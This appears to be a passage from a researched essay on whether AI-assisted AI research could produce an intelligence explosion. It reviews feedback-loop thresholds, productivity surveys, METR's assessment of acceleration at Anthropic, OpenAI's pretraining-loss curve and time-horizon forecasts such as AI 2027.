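A fixed two-week wait would rule out singular growth at any company that applied it to every round, but it wouldn't necessarily keep progress slow. A three-month round would take only about 15 per cent longer. A one-day round would take fifteen times as long, but 24 such rounds would still fit into a year. If each doubled the system's ability, the year's gain would be about 17-million-fold. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's proposals for legislation, which go further and include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

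### Four phases and a ceiling

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can make generation times arbitrarily short. If there is a minimum and each round still multiplies ability by a constant factor, he expects an explosion to have four phases. The table shows an example in which every round doubles ability. Rounds take a year at first, then each is 10 per cent shorter than the last until they reach a minimum of one month. The ceiling on ability is a trillion times its level when the acceleration began.

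| Phase | Generation time | Growth in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | 12 months | doubles every year |
| Acceleration | falls from 12 months to 1 | about 17-million-fold in 9.2 years |
| Machine-speed exponential | 1 month | reaches half the ceiling in about 16 months |
| Plateau | 1 month | 90 per cent of the ceiling about 3 months later |

If rounds had no minimum length, the rounds in this example would add up to exactly ten years, and ability would then be infinite. With the minimum, ability after ten years would be about nine billion times its starting level. The two curves are identical for the first 9.2 years, so a singular model could describe most of the acceleration correctly and still be wrong about the outcome.

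The third phase depends on each round multiplying ability. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would become linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter.

The final plateau might come well before any absolute limit on intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it could still fail to predict a chaotic system. Limited resources could stop progress earlier. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow. The best possible silicon chips and neural networks may also be far worse than the best possible computers and algorithms. An AI system might also get stuck because of weaknesses in the system that started the process, or because its growing complexity made it too hard to improve.

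Training data may be another limit, particularly in fields that depend on knowledge nobody has written down. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that companies now improve their data with help from human experts, who will have little to offer once AI surpasses them. AI systems would then have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it, because reinforcement learning can already generate data of superhuman quality. That argument is most convincing for tasks, such as Go, where a computer can check the result.

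These limits matter for predicting what an explosion would produce. If progress can stop at several different levels, two explosions that began with different hardware or algorithms might end with very different systems. Writers sometimes assume instead that an explosion would end in something close to perfect rationality.

### What a finite record can show

Measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether growth is singular, because the two conditions in Ord's theorem concern everything that happens afterwards. Rounds that have shrunk quickly so far may stop shrinking, and rounds that have barely changed may start to shrink. Even two perfectly regular patterns can be impossible to tell apart in practice. A round that lasts 1/n years is only 2 per cent longer than one that lasts 1/n^1.01 years when n is 10, and only 7 per cent longer when n is 1,000. Only the second pattern fits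 infinitely many rounds into a finite time, but measurements of AI ability are much too rough to detect the difference.

The same problem affects the growth exponent. Ord accepts that an exponent above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is evidence against it, but he considers this evidence limited unless we have good reason to think the exponent will stay the same. He suggests also looking at how the exponent has been changing, and at how quickly and how far companies could shorten their generation times. That last question is partly about engineering, so people can investigate it before an explosion begins.

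Progress could also become dangerously fast without explosive growth. If AI made all research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. A doubling time of one year would fall to about five weeks and stay there. Anyone checking for shrinking doubling times after that would find none, but companies and governments would have a tenth as long as before to respond to each new system.

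## What measurements of AI-assisted research show

During 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published the first detailed figures on how much AI speeds up the people who build it and how fast the resulting models improve. Most of these figures point to faster progress, but that acceleration may depend on companies hiring more researchers and buying more chips every year. It would be self-sustaining only if the pace would keep rising even if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

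### A threshold of 15 per cent

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough test for self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They multiply three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to efficiency

The product measures the strength of the feedback loop. A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models more capable, which adds to research effort, and the extra effort eventually leads to further efficiency gains. If those further gains exceed 1 per cent, the product is above 1 and the acceleration sustains itself.

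The first number, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year and that staff and computing power for experiments do too, so r is 1.

For the third number, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) at about 158.6. Across many models, the score rises by about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of training computing power, so each doubling adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then adds 0.065 points, and for the loop to return the full 1 per cent, each point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

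They have almost no direct evidence for the second number, the gain in research effort from each ECI point. Their rough estimate starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time could not establish that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. In April 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for Claude Mythos Preview's system card (the document that describes a model's tests and risks) reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

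On these figures, the feedback loop has about 56 per cent of the strength needed for an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues also write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

The 9 per cent figure combines a survey about one model with a score for another. The estimate would reach the threshold if the true gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview were nine points instead of 16, and it would fall if the gap were larger than 16.

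The estimate also treats a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research effort, although research needs computing power as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third, quadrupling its productivity multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the fourfold figure very likely to be too high.

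However, an average over 16 points understates the current gain per point if gains have risen recently. For example, if productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four brought a gain of about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

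The return to research is probably the weakest part, because published estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much. The table uses five estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and assumes for each that research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
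| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| Pretraining (the value they use) | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| All stages of training, a later estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, the 9 per cent figure is already above the threshold. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now that AI systems do so much of the work, which would lower r again. So the calibration usefully defines what to measure, but it can't establish which side of the threshold AI companies are on.

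### Surveys, merged code and tokens

Other surveys report gains smaller than fourfold. In a May 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, technical workers put their own productivity gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. METR (2026) also reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing and earlier research showing that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

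Counting lines of code avoids the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues from this figure that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what individual Anthropic researchers achieve, though others at METR disagree.

Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could at most double their other work, and therefore their code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that they now produce more code for each unit of other work. If code and other work can partly replace each other and have equal weight, eight times the code with the same amount of other work raises output by a factor of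 2.8 (the square root of 8). If code has a weight of one third, output doubles.

But engineers may also write more code because it has become easier to write, and much of it may add little. One commenter on Kwa's post describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. AI-written code can also pass automated tests without being good enough to use. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

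OpenAI's published figures show that token output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started below 1 per cent. The growth is strong evidence that OpenAI's researchers find AI coding worth running on chips they could have used for experiments. It doesn't show how much AI coding helped their research, because tokens and computing power are inputs to research.

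None of these figures measures research progress, meaning better models from the same resources. Engineers who work faster may still have to wait for the same training run. Anthropic has published one comparison of research judgment, in which AI and human researchers each decided what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50 per cent of the time. Making better decisions in such comparisons is different from choosing a research question and answering it.

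### Leaving the research to AI

AI systems do best at research tasks with a score they can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. In other experiments, agents have outperformed human experts at speeding up the training of small language models.

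Cunningham and colleagues report from AI companies' system cards that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on research without a score to optimise. They think much AI research can't be reduced to a score, because researchers have to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when to start over. They took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question and write a paper. It had $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then graded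 the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the authors clearly rejected both papers.

| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

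A lack of ideas doesn't seem to have been the agents' main problem. They proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but ruled them out using small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course afterwards. They finished with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent, although their papers did not meet their own standards. Other AI systems reviewed the papers and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and they never received a favourable review despite dozens of rounds of revision.

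Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's software is less likely to have caused them. But two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The standard was also high. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, it found that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

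These results fit a bottleneck better than a general lack of ability. Engineering now takes little effort, but judging which results are worth pursuing still holds the work back. If judgment remained the bottleneck, each ECI point would eventually add less research effort. But Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, and the models' judgment may improve as their engineering did.

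### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

One way to avoid these difficulties is to measure how fast a company's models improve, rather than measuring the research process. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with unusual access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

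On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

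Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

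The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Progress at OpenAI also became about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, at different times, and Anthropic's doubling could have come from the same kind of reasoning training, introduced later.

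Epoch AI found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models, greater use of reinforcement learning and more computing power used to answer each question. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure came from a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was partly catching up, its models should have accelerated more than the industry as a whole. The figure drops to 1.4 when other developers are included, which is consistent with this. But METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, and the two explanations can both be partly true.

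A one-time jump from a larger model could also look like a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that the data fit quite well if progress jumped once with the Mythos models and then continued at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of pace. On this reading, Anthropic's progress still sped up, but by less than the headline figure.

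### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Benchmarks become less informative as models solve more of them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss as a common measure. Loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any further training. Researchers often express it as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

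OpenAI tested its base models on a fixed sample of its own code and published the results on 22 November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted the losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict smaller gains from each further increase in resources, would have suggested a slowdown.

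The ratio is large partly because the earlier pace was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI calls the sample small.

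gw argues that ordinary causes explain most of the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had spare computing power to use on several larger training runs in quick succession. In gw's view, any claim that AI assistance caused the change has to do better than this explanation.

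The timing supports gw's explanation, at least for the start of the bend. If Spud's training took three or four months, it began around the end of 2025. OpenAI's hundredfold growth in AI coding happened mostly in the first half of 2026, too late to have caused the first sharp fall in loss, though it could have helped with the models that followed. To separate the causes, outsiders would need to know how much computing power went into each model and how many people worked on it, but OpenAI's chart gives only the losses. OpenAI should eventually use up its delayed research and spare chips. If loss keeps falling at this rate afterward, AI assistance will become a more likely explanation.

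Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises loss as a research tool but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 4.5 points per doubling, that 22-point gap corresponds to about thirty times as much training compute, none of which appears in the loss.

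Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equal loss, ECI scores rose about half as fast as for the best such models overall (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' unpublished models.

A faster fall in loss hasn't produced an equally clear change in capability scores. In a note of 5 December, which the Swedish news site Techkoll describes, METR tries to explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend while two capability indices, the ECI and METR's MCI, did not. Its hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so two models can predict text equally well and still gain different amounts from long reasoning. Until someone confirms this hypothesis or finds a better one,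 a sevenfold acceleration in loss is not evidence that AI abilities are growing seven times as fast.

### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the step of the loop from more capable models to more research labour much stronger in light of the Anthropic findings, because the models seem to add more labour than he had expected. The findings are less informative about whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Progress sped up without faster growth in training computing power, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But computing power could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and the data don't test that. METR saw no serious bottlenecks for the next twelve months, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones.

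Davidson also thinks research effort may now produce more progress than he had assumed. The case for this is stronger if AI did not cause the acceleration, because something else must then have made progress easier, unless hiring or the growth in computing power for experiments also sped up. He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that the evidence "could still go either way".

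A doubled pace doesn't require a loop above the threshold. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, suppose that growth in staff and chips produces one unit of progress, and that the loop has half the strength it needs. The first unit leads to another half, that half leads to a quarter, and so on:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

Progress eventually becomes twice as fast as it would be without feedback, and then stops accelerating. If the feedback has the 56 per cent strength implied by the 9 per cent estimate, progress becomes about 2.3 times as fast. Later rounds of feedback take effect only as new models are put into use, so the pace would rise for some time before levelling off, and could look self-sustaining until then.

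A loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubled pace on its way to higher ones, so neither METR's result nor a faster fall in loss can distinguish it from a loop at half strength. The measurements make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The best estimate is about twofold, but the range extends down to almost no change. All the measurements were made while companies were rapidly adding researchers and chips, so they can't show what would happen without that growth. If the loop is at half strength and companies stopped expanding, progress would slow again, even with AI doing much of the research.

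## Forecasts that assume each doubling comes sooner

Some of the best-known current forecasts apply the doubling-time argument to a measure that Yudkowsky didn't have in 1996, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. A month later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used it to help date a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027.

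### From one hour to 27

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate its chance of success at every task length. The agent's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

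The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 is about 4.75 doublings in twenty months, or one every 4.2 months, but the two measurements used different sets of tasks. METR had to change the set because its previous one gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

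An earlier change shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. For METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, the organisation expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and tested 14 models again. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, which is worth about ten weeks of progress at the current pace, and one version of GPT-4 lost 57 per cent. The doubling times changed too:

| Models included | Doubling time with the original tasks | Doubling time with the January 2026 tasks |
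|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using the old scores for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than the doubling time for the trend since 2019, but longer than the 89 days METR reported in January. The estimates cover different periods and tasks, so we can't tell from them whether doublings got longer or shorter during 2026.

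The human times are also uncertain. METR measured how long people took for only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that last eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. No one has tested whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

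### The arithmetic of a shrinking percentage

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came with a separate timelines forecast, part of which extended METR's trend until AI could replace a company's best programmers. The forecasters gave some weight to steady exponential growth, and a little under half to a version in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. One reason was that horizons already seemed to be growing faster in 2024 than before. The other was that they thought longer tasks require fewer and fewer new skills, so a system that can do a one-month project has less to learn before it can do a two-month project than a system moving from one-day to two-day projects.

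If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, the total time for infinitely many doublings is the length of the first divided by that percentage. With a first doubling of 3.6 months and a reduction of 10 per cent, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.6/0.1 = 36 months. The growth exponent is about 1.15, a little above the threshold of 1. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours and counts 167 working hours as a month and 2,000 as a year.

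| Each doubling is shorter by | Months until a one-month task | Until a one-year task | Until a 100-year task | Until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 22 | 46 | never |
| 5% | 9.1 | 20 | 35 | 72 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 17 | 27 | 36 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 13.5 | 17 | 18 |

Counting from November 2026, the horizon becomes infinite in May 2028 if each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last, in November 2029 if it takes 10 per cent less, and in November 2032 if it takes 5 per cent less. All four rows reach a one-month task within six weeks of one another, so it would be hard to distinguish them by measurement at that point. METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, ran from just under three hours to just over twelve. A forecaster therefore has to choose the percentage largely by judgment, even though the choice changes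 the date by years.

### Titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast. One of its main objections was that the forecast date hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start. This is because the formula above includes the first doubling time and the percentage, but not the starting horizon. If the horizon in November 2026 were 27 seconds instead of 27 hours, the 10 per cent curve would still go to infinity 36 months later.

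Titotal also argued that the forecasters had given little justification for the curve and that it didn't fit the past. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the doubling time falls by 1.2 months every year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days, or 4.4 months, for the first part of 2025. Extending the curve back from there gives a doubling time of more than eleven months in 2019, but METR found a fairly steady trend of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR also fitted a hyperbola to the data for models released up to March 2025, but an exponential fitted much better.

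The forecasters accepted some of the errors and revised the model, but they kept giving weight to shrinking doubling times. They relied mainly on the general argument that an AI system able to do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If such a system arrives by some date, the horizon must get from 27 hours to infinity in a finite time, which steady doublings can't do. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the doubling times have already begun to shrink, or that they shrink by a regular percentage. Horizons could double steadily for years and then rise sharply when researchers removed one remaining weakness.

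Starting from one hour in March 2025, the old seven-month trend gives a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026, and a constant doubling time of 4.4 months gives about 23. If the doubling time starts at 4.4 months and shrinks by 5 per cent with each doubling, the horizon reaches about 32 hours. If it shrinks by 10 per cent, the horizon reaches about 51. The measured horizon was 27 hours, between the constant 4.4-month forecast and the 5 per cent one. Because the tasks changed, this is weak evidence about the exact percentage, but it counts against both the old trend and the 10 per cent curve.

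Other comparisons also showed slower progress than *AI 2027* predicted. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it could do 25-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the steeper *AI 2027* curve reached four hours at that reliability by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would catch up. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) themselves concluded that their quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026.

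People who extended the older trends did worse, because they predicted too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the "continuation of trend" figures he published in March 2025 for the end of 2026 were too slow. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, adjusted upwards from a trend that implied somewhat less than 20. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous best model. The forecast's author soon decided that 24 hours was too low, but it now looks close to correct.

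### Two reasons for shorter doublings

The *AI 2027* forecast allowed doubling times to shorten for two reasons. AI could speed up the research that produces better models, or a system's growing skills could carry over to longer tasks, so that each doubling needs less improvement than the last. People often confuse the two because both make doublings come sooner, but only the first is recursive self-improvement.

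The project's later model makes it easier to separate two reasons why each doubling might come sooner. It relates time horizons to effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The first reason is that AI assistance makes effective compute grow faster. The second is that if longer tasks need few new skills, each doubling of the horizon requires a smaller increase in effective compute than the last.

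Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes 3.6 months, and AI assistance makes effective compute grow 25 per cent faster during each doubling than during the one before. Each doubling then takes 20 per cent less time than the last, and the whole infinite series takes 18 months. If research never speeds up but each doubling needs 10 per cent less progress than the last, the series takes 36 months. If both happen, each doubling takes 28 per cent less time (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), and the horizon becomes infinite in about 13 months.

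In the second case, the horizon would go to infinity even if people did all the research at a constant pace. The acceleration would come from using task length to measure ability, much as mean time between failures can become infinite when a system stops failing.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, provides some evidence about the skills argument by using results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises by roughly the same amount each time the task length doubles. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

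This is the reverse of what the skills argument predicts, at least up to tasks of several hours. It may also explain part of the apparent acceleration around 2024. On METR's January 2026 tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour. Between those two models, horizons passed through the range where extra length adds little difficulty, so they could have grown quickly without faster research. This can't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours. The skills argument could still hold for much longer tasks, since a two-year project might well require few abilities that a one-year project doesn't.

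Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an infinite horizon, whatever its cause, would mean only perfect reliability at one kind of task. The system might still learn poorly from experience, need far more examples than a person, or lack creativity, because METR's tasks don't test for those abilities. Other systems might solve much harder problems of the same kind with less computing power. A time horizon also measures task duration, not speed, so there is no particular reason for a round of AI improvement to get shorter as the horizon approaches infinity.

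### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even a finite horizon may be a poor guide to how well agents do ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it hires have no previous knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new staff or freelancers. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

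For its November 2026 update, METR tried tasks that need more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam, who raised the N² objection in 2014, compares these curves with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does research tasks inside those companies. For the same models at 80 per cent success, horizons derived from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons on the original *AI 2027* curve are more than 110 times as long as either company's. He estimates that METR's trend implied a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours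 on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes for its own work.

The 26.7-hour figure may exaggerate the gap. Naam calculated it by estimating models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's direct measurements in November reached 27 hours at 50 per cent success, and a model's horizon at 80 per cent is always shorter. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was less than a fifth as long as its 50 per cent horizon. Naam's post also answers the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

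A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would only delay the forecast. If the time horizon on real work is 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, models need five more doublings to close the gap, which would take 18 months at the current pace of one every 3.6 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, the doubling time for real research is longer than 3.6 months, and we can't use benchmarks to determine whether it is shrinking. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend.

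### The November 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project has been moving away from time horizons, but its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

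By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how far doublings would shorten as effective compute grew, and their answers led to very different dates. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up factor, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and estimate how quickly the result doubles.

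Then METR published its study of the roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took its estimates to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of that speedup by November at less than 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although most of the scenario's measurable predictions were behind schedule.

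All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress by much. By their definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029, and the others had expected it later. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

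Several methods lie behind the 2027 date:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste (judgment about what to investigate) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in staff productivity exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research and development AI does | late 2027 |
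| Extend the rise in productivity gains per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming a software explosion occurs | some time in 2027 |
| Run the project's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The February date is the least secure. It comes from runs that the forecasters had thought very unlikely three months earlier, and such runs tend to have extreme values for other quantities too. When they also required AI to have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

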